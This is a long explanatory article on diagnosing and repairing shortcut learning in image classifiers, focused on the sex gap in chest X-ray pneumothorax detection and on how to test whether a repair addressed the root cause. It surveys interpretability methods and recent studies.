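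The acne result does not rule out a shortcut, because its correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as evidence of one in the original X-ray data. The p-value implies a sample of about 100 networks, which would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.02. Unfairness is therefore unlikely to follow the encoding as consistently as it did in the X-ray data with the wider age difference, but a weaker link is possible. A rank correlation also measures only how consistently unfairness follows the encoding, not how much of the unfairness the encoding produces.

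The method also found a shortcut in networks trained to detect enlarged hearts in CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.469), and some of the networks were fairer than the original and no less accurate.

Shortcut testing requires training a family of new networks, so it tests a training procedure rather than one finished network. It can still help the developer choose a repair. With the wider age difference, removing age information from the representation only about halved the disparity. Balancing the ages in the original data made the networks fairer without lowering AUC, so changing the data seems like the better repair here.

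### Heatmaps

A *heatmap* colours each part of an image by its estimated influence on the score. A simple version uses the gradient,

|∂s/∂xₚ|

where s is the score and xₚ is the brightness of pixel p. If the map for a waterbird lights up the lake, the background becomes a suspect.

The main weakness of heatmaps is that they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it has learned from them, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out. A blond-hair classifier should use the pixels that show hair. If it relies on hair length as a shortcut, the heatmap will highlight the same pixels as if it relied on color, and will look reasonable. Jung and colleagues' hair-length edits suggest that this happens.

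A shortcut can also have no particular location. For example, a certain scanner's contrast affects the whole X-ray, so a map may highlight the lungs whether the network responds to disease or to contrast. Nothing in that map would lead someone to suspect the scanner, though anyone who already does can test for it in other ways.

Gradients can also be unreliable estimates of influence, especially in vision transformers. The same 2025 paper used gradients to select the internal features that mattered most for a prediction, then measured how much of the network's output those features could reproduce. Correcting the gradients for noise raised that share from 74% to 94% for a standard vision transformer and from 52% to 82% for CLIP. These figures are for internal features and don't directly measure the accuracy of pixel heatmaps, but heatmaps based on uncorrected gradients have the same source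 of noise.

Heatmaps are therefore useful for choosing which features to test with counterfactual pairs, but a normal-looking heatmap is weak evidence that the model isn't using a shortcut.

### Sparse autoencoders

Looking inside the network could show what it responds to as well as where. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off tests several explanations at once. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. One common version computes

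z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation vector, z holds the feature strengths, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b so that the reconstruction x̂ is as close to x as possible. A person can then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example "graffiti". In the 2025 paper on residual replacement models, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged these features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

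In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) expanded CLIP's 768 activations per layer into 49,152 features. They amplified 12,000 features from the last layer, and 1,322 (11%) clearly pushed CLIP's answers towards a small set of concepts. The rest may work only in combination or affect concepts outside the test vocabulary. But we would also expect this result if much of the encoded information had little influence on the answer.

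Joseph and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of the background on Waterbirds. CLIP classified the birds by comparing each image with a text description of each class, without training on the dataset. For each layer, they selected the features that were more active with one kind of background and set them to zero. They used validation images to choose how large the difference in activity had to be. A strict rule required this threshold to maximise both overall and worst-group accuracy, while a relaxed rule let the other groups lose up to 4 points.

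| Features set to zero | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 68.8% |
| Background features, strict rule, best layer (2) | 24.6% | 69.0% |
| Background features, relaxed rule, best layer (5) | 36.6% | 70.1% |
| Random features, relaxed rule, layer 5 | 22.4% | 68.6% |

The percentages fit a group of 642 images. If the group is that size, the strict rule corrected 14 more images and the relaxed rule 91 more. The larger gain suggests that background features contribute to the failure. But that gain came from the best of 36 combinations of layer and autoencoder, and some of the others lowered worst-group accuracy.

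The random control is also weaker than it looks. Joseph and colleagues report that only about 300 to 700 of the 49,152 features (about 1%) are typically active for an image patch. A randomly chosen feature is therefore usually already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. A fairer control would remove features that are as active as the background features but respond to something else.

Even after the best ablation, CLIP misclassified 63% of the worst group. The background may still be affecting its predictions through other features or layers. Alternatively, the background may not be the main problem, and CLIP may match some waterbirds poorly to the description of their class. Changing the background behind the same birds would help distinguish these explanations.

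### Circuits

A *circuit* is a set of components or connections in a network that can produce a certain behaviour on its own. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by switching off everything else to see whether the behaviour remains, and by switching off the circuit to see whether the behaviour stops.

The method in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features. It starts at the last layer with the features that most affect a class's score, then finds the features in the previous layer that most affect those, and continues back to the first layer. For one photograph of a freight car, the circuit included features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Graffiti is common on the freight cars in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but a freight car without graffiti is still a freight car.

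The researchers examined seven ImageNet classes known to have such misleading features. For each class, they found the feature in the circuit of a single image and ablated it. The probability that the network ranked a real member of the class above an image with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. The increase in probability was about four-fifths of that from SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of each class.

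This is good evidence that the ablated features influenced the predictions, though the comparison doesn't include a random ablation. Recognising a shortcut in a circuit is harder when nobody has reported one. Someone who didn't know about the graffiti would have to decide which of the three features doesn't belong, which is easy for freight cars but could be very hard for a chest X-ray.

A drop in output when a circuit is switched off is not enough to validate the circuit. In the same paper, switching off the circuits found in a standard vision transformer removed 99.6% of its output for the class, averaged over circuit sizes, but even switching off randomly chosen features removed 78.1%.

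### When different images give different circuits

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the connections between components that a vision transformer needs to recognise a class. They run the network on a photograph and on a copy with the object painted out, then replace the signal in one connection with the corresponding signal from the copy. If the score barely changes, they leave that connection out of the circuit. In a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the class.

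They repeated the search 20 times for each class, using a different sample of 128 images each time. Circuits for the same class had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, where overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each would share 75 at an overlap of 0.6 and 89 at 0.8. They found 34.5% of the connections in at least 90% of the runs.

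Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences as redundancy, meaning the network has several partly overlapping routes to the same answer. But some of the variation probably comes from the search itself. They note that small differences in which connections it selects can compound, and that the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 to 128 images. If the overlap leveled off below 1 with much larger samples, redundancy would be a more convincing explanation.

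Redundancy makes it risky to call a particular set of connections the root cause. Suppose information about the background can reach the output through two routes, and either is enough to produce the wrong answer. Ablating one route doesn't change the answer, which could lead an investigator to conclude that the background doesn't matter. Repairing only that route would also leave the failure in place.

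The background could still be the cause even if it acts through different connections in different samples. It is therefore safer to name the background as the cause and treat the connections as how it acts. The investigator can then ablate the connections that recur across samples, together and separately, and measure the effect on images that weren't used to find them.

These circuits are poorly suited to finding a background shortcut. The painted-out copies keep the original background, so connections that carry only background information show no difference between the original image and its copy, and are left out of the circuit. To find them, an investigator would have to keep the bird and change the background.

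Żukowska and colleagues did something similar for misleading text. CLIP can misclassify an object when the name of another object is written on the image. They compared images with and without such text to find the connections involved. Suppressing the text's effect in those connections cut the success rate of one such attack from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

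Another of their experiments shows why a random control matters. They used the circuits for three kinds of weapon to stop CLIP from matching harmless photographs to captions with added danger words. This lowered the rate of such mistakes from 11.7% to about 5%, but applying the same procedure to random connections lowered it to about 9%. So about 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

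### Finding a shortcut without group labels

The Waterbirds ablation by Joseph and colleagues required background labels. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use only the class labels and the network's mistakes. They first break the representations of image patches into a small number of *concepts*, such as "sea" or "bird", whose strengths can't be negative. For each misclassified image with representation a, they then calculate

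a′ = a − d∇L

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to a, and d is the size of the step. The network's weights stay the same, and a′ is a nearby representation that should give a better answer.

They look at which concepts appear or disappear between a and a′. If the network relies on the sea to recognise waterbirds, the step should add "sea" to waterbirds the network missed and remove it from landbirds the network called waterbirds. A concept's bias score is the average of the net rates at which the step adds it to the missed waterbirds and removes it from the misclassified landbirds. Net rates of 60% and 70%, for example, give a score of 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as signs of a shortcut.

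They then removed the suspected concepts from the representation of every test image, without retraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Original network | Suspected concepts removed | Equally many random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is strong evidence that the background was outweighing the bird in some of these images. In those images, the network gave the right answer once the background concepts were removed, so the representation must have contained enough information about the bird. About 36% of the worst group still failed, for reasons this test doesn't identify.

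The CelebA result is less certain because the figure for random concepts has a standard error of 17.9 points. The suspected concepts also matched the recorded gender only weakly. The patches that activated them suggested hair shape and length instead, which agrees with Jung and colleagues' finding that hair length can affect the answer. A search limited to the recorded attribute might have missed this.

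The method assumes that the network's mistakes come mostly from shortcuts, which isn't always true. Suppose a network misses waterbirds on land because it has seen too few of them to recognise their feet in grass. The gradient step could then add "webbed feet" to these images. If it also removed that concept from landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, a legitimate feature could get a high bias score. Someone therefore has to check each concept before removing it. The method also needs enough misclassified images.

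### Removing a concept and retraining

It is easier for a person to spot and remove an unwanted concept in a concept bottleneck model, the type of model that CB-SLICE examines, because the concepts already have names. Enouen and Galhotra explain in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) why deleting the concept is often not enough:

- **Other concepts may carry the same information.** A model without "lake background" could still recognise a lake from "reeds" and "blue".
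- **The model may have little else to go on.** If it relied heavily on the deleted concept, its accuracy could collapse.

Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the removal. A person or a language model marks the concepts that shouldn't matter. CBDebug then measures how strongly each of these concepts is present in each training image and uses this as an approximate label for the shortcut. These labels substitute for the group labels that retraining methods such as resampling need.

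Enouen and Galhotra report higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, and sets of skin images and everyday photographs, with feedback from people as well as a language model. The result depends on that feedback being right. A concept that looks irrelevant to a person may be a real sign of disease, and marking it as a shortcut would teach the model to ignore it.

### Models that answer questions about images

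Models that answer questions about images can also fail because they lack a fact. Someone might show such a model a photograph of a temple and ask when it was built. A wrong answer could mean that the model didn't recognise the temple, or that it did but couldn't supply the date. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) separates these cases with a series of tests:

1. **Does the model recognise the temple?** If not, the researchers check whether it failed only because they had degraded the image. If so, the fault is in the visual evidence, and otherwise the temple is unknown to the model.
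2. **If it recognises the temple, does it answer the original question correctly?** If so, there is no failure.
3. **If the answer is wrong, does naming the temple in the question help?** If so, the model knows the date but couldn't recall it from the image. If not, the date is unknown to the model.

The researchers also train a small probe for each of these decisions. They caution that the categories describe how a model behaves under the tests and should not be taken as the true cause of each error.

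The categories can still help explain a gap between subgroups. Suppose a model answers questions about temples less accurately for one region than for another. If most of the additional errors occur because the model doesn't recognise the temple, the developer should consider adding photographs from the region with lower accuracy. If the model answers correctly once the question names the temple, it already has the facts, and the problem is more likely how it connects them to the image.

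## How was the gap between men and women in chest X-ray models explained?

The earlier example of a treatment device that is more common in men is based on a real case. The disease was *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. Researchers first suspected the training data, then women's anatomy, and finally the chest drains that doctors use to treat the disease.

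### Training only on women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues studied how the share of women in the training data affects a network's results. They used CheXpert and the NIH dataset, which has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They trained networks on data that was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, kept the number of images of each disease the same for both sexes, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

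All three network designs performed worse on each sex when trained only on the other. When a sex made up 25% of the training data, performance on that sex, averaged across the diseases, was still worse than with balanced training. But raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant further improvement.

Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to anatomical differences, because images of one sex are unfamiliar to a network trained on the other. If anatomy were the whole explanation, a network trained only on women should do at least as well on women as on men. But for pneumothorax, it did worse on women than on men, a result that Ferrante and Echeveste cite.

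### The breast-tissue hypothesis

Breast tissue absorbs some of the X-rays and can leave the lungs underexposed in the image. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this makes diseases harder to detect in women.

Weng and colleagues first changed how they sampled the images. Some NIH patients have as many as 184 images, so a few people can dominate the results. They therefore used one image per patient. They chose one showing the disease if there was one, because the automatic labelling could turn a report of "no change from previous" into the label "no finding". They then trained networks on datasets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten random splits, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

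On NIH, the networks detected pneumothorax better in men whatever the share of women in training, but on CheXpert they detected it better in women. This reversal is the best evidence against breast tissue as the main cause, since breast tissue should affect both datasets in much the same way. It could still have a small effect that another factor outweighs.

Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. This result is weaker evidence because cropping also removes part of the lungs, so the remaining gap could have a different cause from the original one. A more direct test would compare women with more and less breast tissue in the image, matched for hospital, age and X-ray view.

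In a third experiment, they trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps in pneumothorax detection appeared only in tests on NIH, whichever dataset the network had trained on. This suggests that the cause was in the NIH test images or their labels.

Labelling errors are one possible explanation. Choosing an image with the disease for each patient improved results more on NIH than on CheXpert. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that NIH has more labelling errors. The expert relabelling described earlier would show whether those errors are more common among women.

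### The chest-drain hypothesis

Olesen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the breast-tissue study, used slice discovery to look for the unknown factor. They grouped images with and without pneumothorax separately, then ranked the groups by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (0 or 1).

The best and worst groups differed in how many patients had a chest drain. The network gave higher pneumothorax scores to patients with drains, among both men and women. Its predictions were worst for patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, and for those who had a drain but no pneumothorax. (One sentence in the paper describes the drains in the worst groups the other way round, but it conflicts with these results and is probably a slip.)

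Men and women also had drains at different rates. The table gives the share of patients with a drain, first for men and then for women, and the sex for which models did better in the earlier study by Weng and colleagues.

| Dataset | Drains in patients with pneumothorax | Drains in patients without it | Better results in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 49.5% / 42.8% | Not labelled | Men |
| CheXpert | 50.5% / 50.2% | 23.0% / 14.7% | Women |

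A simple calculation shows why these differences could reverse the gap. Suppose a network looks only at the drain. If a share p of patients with pneumothorax and a share q of those without it have a drain, the network's AUC is

1/2 + (p − q)/2

On CheXpert, this gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, because a drain is more often misleading in men. On NIH, if q is the same for both sexes, the value is about 0.03 higher for men. The drain hypothesis therefore predicts the correct direction of the gap in both datasets, which the breast tissue hypothesis cannot do.

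Olesen and colleagues then compared AUC for men and women on CheXpert. The difference was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not when drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

### How large an effect could drains have?

A real network also responds to signs of the disease, so a difference in drain frequency should usually affect it less than it affects a network that sees only drains. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, provide figures for a rough estimate of this effect. They trained networks on CheXpert and tested how well the networks separated 300 images with pneumothorax from 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. On NIH images, the AUC was 0.81 when all the pneumothorax images showed a drain and 0.66 when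 none did.

Because AUC averages over pairs of patients, a difference of 6.7 percentage points in drain frequency among those with pneumothorax would create a gap of about

0.067 × (0.81 − 0.66) = 0.01

If the NIH gap is several times larger, drains in patients with pneumothorax can't explain all of it. The rest could come from drains in patients without pneumothorax, if those drains are also more common in one sex, or from something else.

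Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also report a result that fits the drain hypothesis poorly. When they divided the results by drain status and sex, AUC was higher overall for women. In each test, men and women with pneumothorax had the same drain status, so unequal drain frequency can't explain the difference. The tests were small, and they report no significance test for this difference. A larger study could settle this by comparing men with women twice, once among patients with drains and once among patients without them.

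### Weaknesses of the drain-balanced test

The most serious limitation is that Olesen and colleagues ran the test only on CheXpert. They had no drain labels for NIH patients without pneumothorax, so they could not balance that dataset in the same way. Yet NIH is the dataset where women had the worse results, and where the large gaps appeared when Weng and colleagues swapped the datasets. The test therefore did not cover the gap that prompted the investigation. The most useful next step would be to label drains in the remaining NIH patients and repeat the comparison.

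A p-value above 0.1 does not show that the networks perform equally well on men and women. The test compared ten training runs, so it mostly reflects how much the networks vary, not how much the results would change with other patients. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels. If these were evenly divided by sex and diagnosis, and the AUC was about 0.8, the difference in AUC between the sexes would have a standard error of about 0.03. Even a network that used only drains would have a gap of about that size.

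A better analysis would state in advance how small a gap counts as closed, then report the remaining gap with an interval based on resampling patients. Under the same assumptions, showing that the remaining gap is below 0.02 would take about 17,000 images with drain labels.

The best and worst groups also differed in which other diseases the patients had, which Olesen and colleagues acknowledge as another possible explanation. Balancing the other diseases while leaving the drains unequal would help test this. If the gap disappeared, drains would be a less convincing explanation. Patients with a drain may also have had a larger pneumothorax, so balancing the drains could have balanced severity as well.

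A more direct test would be to edit the drains out of the images and compare the model's results for men and women again. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents an image editor for this kind of test. It also proposes training several classifiers on data where the shortcut is linked to the disease to different degrees. Removing the shortcut from the images should change the scores most for the classifier trained on the strongest link.

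The RadEdit experiment described earlier showed that a classifier can depend heavily on drains. But to explain the sex gap, researchers would need to measure AUC for men and women before and after the edit.

Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains in the CheXpert images. They discarded images they couldn't agree on, so the remaining ones probably show clearer cases. Random mistakes would make the balancing incomplete and leave some of the gap in place, so they can't easily explain why the gap shrank. Mistakes that depend on sex are more worrying. If the students missed drains more often in women, for example, part of the recorded difference in drain frequency would not be real. Radiologists could test this by labelling a random sample of images from each sex, including discarded ones.

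Balancing changed the test patients, not the network. The result therefore suggests why this network scored differently on men and women, but not whether a different training set would have prevented the gap. To test that, researchers could retrain the network on data in which drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax, keeping the number of images and the share of women the same, and then test it on patients with the natural mix of drains. If the drain hypothesis is right, the gap should shrink on these patients too.

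### ECG cables and atelectasis

Olesen and colleagues ran the same search on *atelectasis*, in which part of the lung loses its air and shrinks. This time, the images in the best and worst groups seemed to differ in whether they showed ECG cables, the wires that connect a patient to a heart monitor. The researchers labelled 100 images from each group, though they were not medical experts.

| Patients | Worst group with cables | Best group with cables |
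|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

Cables accompany wrong answers in patients without the disease and right answers in patients with it, as they would if the model used cables as a shortcut. But this is only an association. Patients on a heart monitor are often sicker and more likely to be lying down, and either could change how the lungs look. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may explain the gap between men and women in atelectasis detection, but they don't report how common cables are in each sex or test the gap with cables balanced. Testing the explanation would start with those two steps, followed by editing the cables out of the X-rays.

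### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies give clearer evidence that models use drains than that drains explain the sex gap. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays and their written reports. On the NIH dataset, five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains than in those without. The gaps between men and women seemed small, but the researchers measured them on a different dataset, MIMIC-CXR, so the two results can't be linked.

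*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons on NIH, using linear probes trained on the representations of one of those six models. The final probe's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and it did not differ notably between men and women. This fits the drain hypothesis, because drains that raise a model's AUC so little should cause almost no sex gap.

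However, the drain labels in that study are doubtful. For patients without pneumothorax, they came from another network, which found drains in 46% of the test images. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found that three labelled "no drain" contained one.

The sex gap may be less general than the early studies suggested. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, resampling by patient to account for repeated images of the same person. They found significant differences in AUC between men and women in only one dataset. But they trained only a simple classifier on top of existing networks, whereas the earlier studies trained whole networks, which may learn shortcuts differently.

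Age is another possible confounder. *Sex-, Age-, and Projection-Related Variability in Pneumothorax and Pulmonary Mass Detection Frequencies* (2026) reports that women aged 41 to 80 in NIH were more likely than men of the same age to have a pneumothorax label. The difference was not significant among younger adults or patients over 80. The men and women with pneumothorax may therefore differ in age, so a repeat of the drain-balanced test should also balance age.

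Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, come closest to the missing experiment because they changed how the model uses drains. In their CheXpert training data, 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, as did 25% of those without it. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where only the patients with pneumothorax had drains, and 0.23 where only the patients without it did. They then adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. This gave an AUC of 0.73 on both sets of test images.

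So the network must have contained useful information about the disease, but the drains had outweighed it. However, Kina and Petersen compared images by drain status, not by sex, and their test set had only 100 images. A further study could apply the same adjustment to a larger test set with the natural mix of drains. Measuring AUC for men and women before and after would show how much of the sex gap depends on the shortcut.

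## What would show that the root cause has been removed?

A closed gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the root cause has been removed. Suppose a developer retrains a chest X-ray model to stop it from relying on treatment devices, and the gap between men and women closes. A successful repair would close the gap, but so would keeping the original model and lowering the threshold for women until their score matched the men's.

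How strongly a result supports a repair depends on how much more likely the result is after a repair than after a patch:

odds of a repair after the result = odds before × P(result | repair) / P(result | patch)

The most useful tests are those that patches usually fail. If the women's score rises after 95% of repairs and 90% of patches, seeing it rise multiplies the odds of a repair by only 1.06. If removing the device from the images leaves the answers unchanged after 90% of repairs and 10% of patches, seeing that result multiplies the odds by 9.

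### A patch and a repair that both close the gap

In the earlier example, 50% of diseased men and 30% of diseased women have a device, and the model's sensitivity depends only on whether the patient has one. The table adds a patch and a repair to this example.

| Sensitivity | Original | Patch | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a device | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Men without a device | 60% | 60% | 80% |
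| Women with a device | 90% | 93% | 80% |
| Women without a device | 60% | 67.3% | 80% |
| All men | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| All women | 69% | 75% | 80% |

The patch could be a lower threshold for women, which would also cause more false alarms. Both changes close the 6-point gap but give different results on most of the following tests. For the first two rows, we assume that editing out the device, or ablating the network's internal feature for it, has the same effect as the device not being there in the first place.

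| Test | Original | Patch | Repair | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit out the device in patients who have one | Sensitivity falls 30 points in both sexes | Falls 30 points in men, 26 in women | No change | Almost no change in either sex |
| Ablate the internal device feature in all patients | Falls 15 points in men, 9 in women | Falls 15 points in men, 8 in women | No change | No larger fall than from ablating an equally active, unrelated feature |
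| Measure sensitivity in men without a device | 60% | 60% | 80% | Rises about as much as in women without a device |
| Test where 30% of men and 50% of women have a device | Men 69%, women 75% | Men 69%, women 80% | Both 80% | Gap stays closed |
| Measure sensitivity in all men | 75% | 75% | 80% | Does not fall |

Men without a device are outside the subgroup that prompted the investigation, but the same cause affects them, so removing it should help them too. The patch doesn't help them, because the developer applied it only to women.

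Changing how common the device is works as a test because the developer tuned the patch to one mix of patients. If a share m of diseased men and a share w of diseased women have a device, the patched model's gap in percentage points is

(60 + 30m) − (67.3 + 25.7w)

The gap is almost zero at the original shares of 0.5 and 0.3, but it would be 11 points at a hospital where 70% of diseased men and 10% of diseased women have a device. The repaired model would have no gap at either hospital.

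A test set with equal device rates for both sexes can't show by itself that the model has been repaired. If 40% of each sex have a device, the patched model does 6 points better on women than on men, but even the original model has no gap. The original model's result supports the device as the explanation for its earlier gap, but it also shows that an unrepaired model can pass this test. The developer should therefore test several combinations of device rates, including one that reverses the original difference between the sexes.

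Testing a model on images that reverse a correlation in its training data can expose a shortcut that ordinary validation misses. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected real chest X-rays so that all the enlarged hearts in training appeared in front-to-back images and all the healthy ones in back-to-front images. The network was 97.9% accurate on validation images with the same pattern, but only about 40% accurate on images with the pattern reversed.

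The original model should also be tested on data where the association is reversed. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods on such data. On an artificial dataset of digits, the methods gave no substantial gain over the baseline until the association in the training data was stronger than 85%. If a repair brings no improvement, the original model may have relied little on the shortcut.

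The last test, on all men, checks for levelling down, which means narrowing the gap with women by making the model worse for men. Both changes pass, although the repair lowers sensitivity by 10 points for patients with a device. Among 100 diseased men and 100 diseased women, the repair raises the number of cases detected from 144 to 160. The developer should still report the lower sensitivity, because a hospital may have many patients with devices.

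Sensitivity alone can't show that the model was fixed, because a model that labeled every X-ray as diseased would pass all five tests. The developer therefore also has to measure false alarms in the same four groups. If the model was relying on the device as a shortcut, ending that reliance should reduce false alarms among healthy patients who have the device.

Editing and ablation are less useful if the cause isn't a shortcut. If the cause was a careless annotator, for example, the developer can check whether correcting the labels also improved the model's performance on men whose scans the same annotator had labelled.

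### Controls for the repair and for the tests

The developer should write down the predictions before retraining, including the expected size of each change. For example, they might predict that sensitivity in men without a device will rise by at least 10 percentage points.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) repaired bird classifiers by training them on edited images, and predicted what share of the edits could be faulty without the repair failing. A faulty edit replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. The predicted limits were 10% when the other edits changed only the background and 50% when they also changed a misleading watermark. Both were too high. Correcting for the rarity of one class lowered them to 3% and 21%, which fit the results well. But Alavi made this correction after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new data.

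Retraining can help even if the diagnosis is wrong, because the network sees more images and trains for longer. A *control repair* measures this effect. It uses as many images and training steps as the real repair but targets an irrelevant feature, such as the letter that marks the left or right side of an X-ray. Suppose the device repair raises sensitivity in women without a device from 60% to 80%, and the control repair raises it to 66%. Then only 14 of the 20 points are evidence that targeting the device mattered.

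Zhang and colleagues used a similar control on CIFAR-10, after training networks with a misleading pattern on images of one class. Examples that targeted the error reduced it more than the same amount of general data. They also gave the targeted examples to matched networks without the error and found no evident harm. But the researchers already knew what the error was, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have found it.

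These tests also need controls, like the control edits described earlier. To see whether a network still depended on a shortcut, Alavi first compared the effect of editing the shortcut with the effect of harmless changes such as cropping. This comparison wrongly flagged 9 of 28 edits to shortcuts he had already repaired. The false alarms disappeared when he compared each edit with one of the same kind, such as replacing one land background with another. He chose the second comparison only after seeing the false alarms.

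Two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance, so the developer should train several with each method. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs per method give a 95% interval of about 4.4 points on either side of the measured difference between the methods. The developer can also resample the patients to include the uncertainty from which patients were chosen.

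The final test needs new patients, just as confirming a slice does. If a developer tries ten equally good repairs on one test set, and their scores have independent errors of about 3 points, the top-scoring one will look nearly 5 points better than it is.

With only 100 diseased patients of each sex, the original model would show no significant gap about five times in six, even though its true gap is 6 points. An *equivalence test* instead requires evidence that the gap is small. The developer states the largest gap that would not matter, and the repair passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap (a 90% interval for a test at the 5% level) lies within that limit. If the true sensitivity is 80% for both sexes, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,100 diseased patients of each sex for a limit of 5 points, and about 3,000 for a limit of 3 points.

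Counterfactual pairs need far fewer patients because each patient is their own comparison. If removing the device changes none of the model's answers for 100 patients, the true flip rate is probably below 3%.

### When another shortcut takes over

A repair can remove one shortcut and make another more harmful. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) with UrbanCars, a dataset they made by pasting cars and other objects onto backgrounds. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, and 95% have a matching object nearby, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

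Li and colleagues then trained networks with group DRO, using labels for the background but not for the object. The table shows accuracy calculated from their results.

| Test images | Standard training | Group DRO with background labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Only the background is misleading | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Only the object is misleading | 86.5% | 69.1% |
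| Both are misleading | 29.3% | 39.5% |

Accuracy improved on the hardest images but fell by 17 points on images where only the object was misleading. Worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown this drop, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting the effect of each shortcut separately.

The same trade-off appeared with Just Train Twice, a method that retrains with more weight on the images that a briefly trained network gets wrong. The network learned the background before the object. When the brief training lasted one pass through the data, the method reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but increased the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, the background gap grew to 23.3 points and the object gap fell to 5.3.

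The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark, and networks learned to use it to recognize cartons. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for a standard network and 36 points for one trained to rely less on texture. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference between the two networks is three images.

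To explain how such trade-offs can arise, Alavi uses a model that adds up the features' contributions. Suppose the car contributes 1.5 to the right answer. The background contributes 3 and the object 2, or −3 and −2 if they are misleading. The network is right if the total is positive.

| Image | Total before repair | Total after removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is misleading | 6.5 | 3.5 |
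| Only the background is misleading | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Only the object is misleading | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both are misleading | −3.5 | −0.5 |

After the repair, the network fails whenever the object is misleading, because a helpful background no longer makes up for it. The object has the same influence as before, since swapping it changes the score by 4 both before and after the repair. But the swap changes the answer on every background after the repair, when previously it did so only on misleading ones. A higher flip rate therefore doesn't show that the network relies more on the object. The developer should also compare the change in score, provided the two networks' scores are on the same scale.

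This could explain the group DRO results, but probably not those for CutMix, a method that pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix increased the background gap from 15 to 45 points and lowered accuracy from 28% to 10% when both features were misleading. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut never worsens performance on the worst group, so CutMix more likely increased the network's reliance on the background.

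Alavi reproduced the trade-off with photographs of birds pasted onto real backgrounds, adding a watermark as a second shortcut. He repaired the networks by varying the background, the watermark or both in the training images. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Features varied in training | Accuracy when only the background is misleading | Accuracy when only the watermark is misleading | Worst-group accuracy |
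|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | Not given here | 93.5% | 93.4% |
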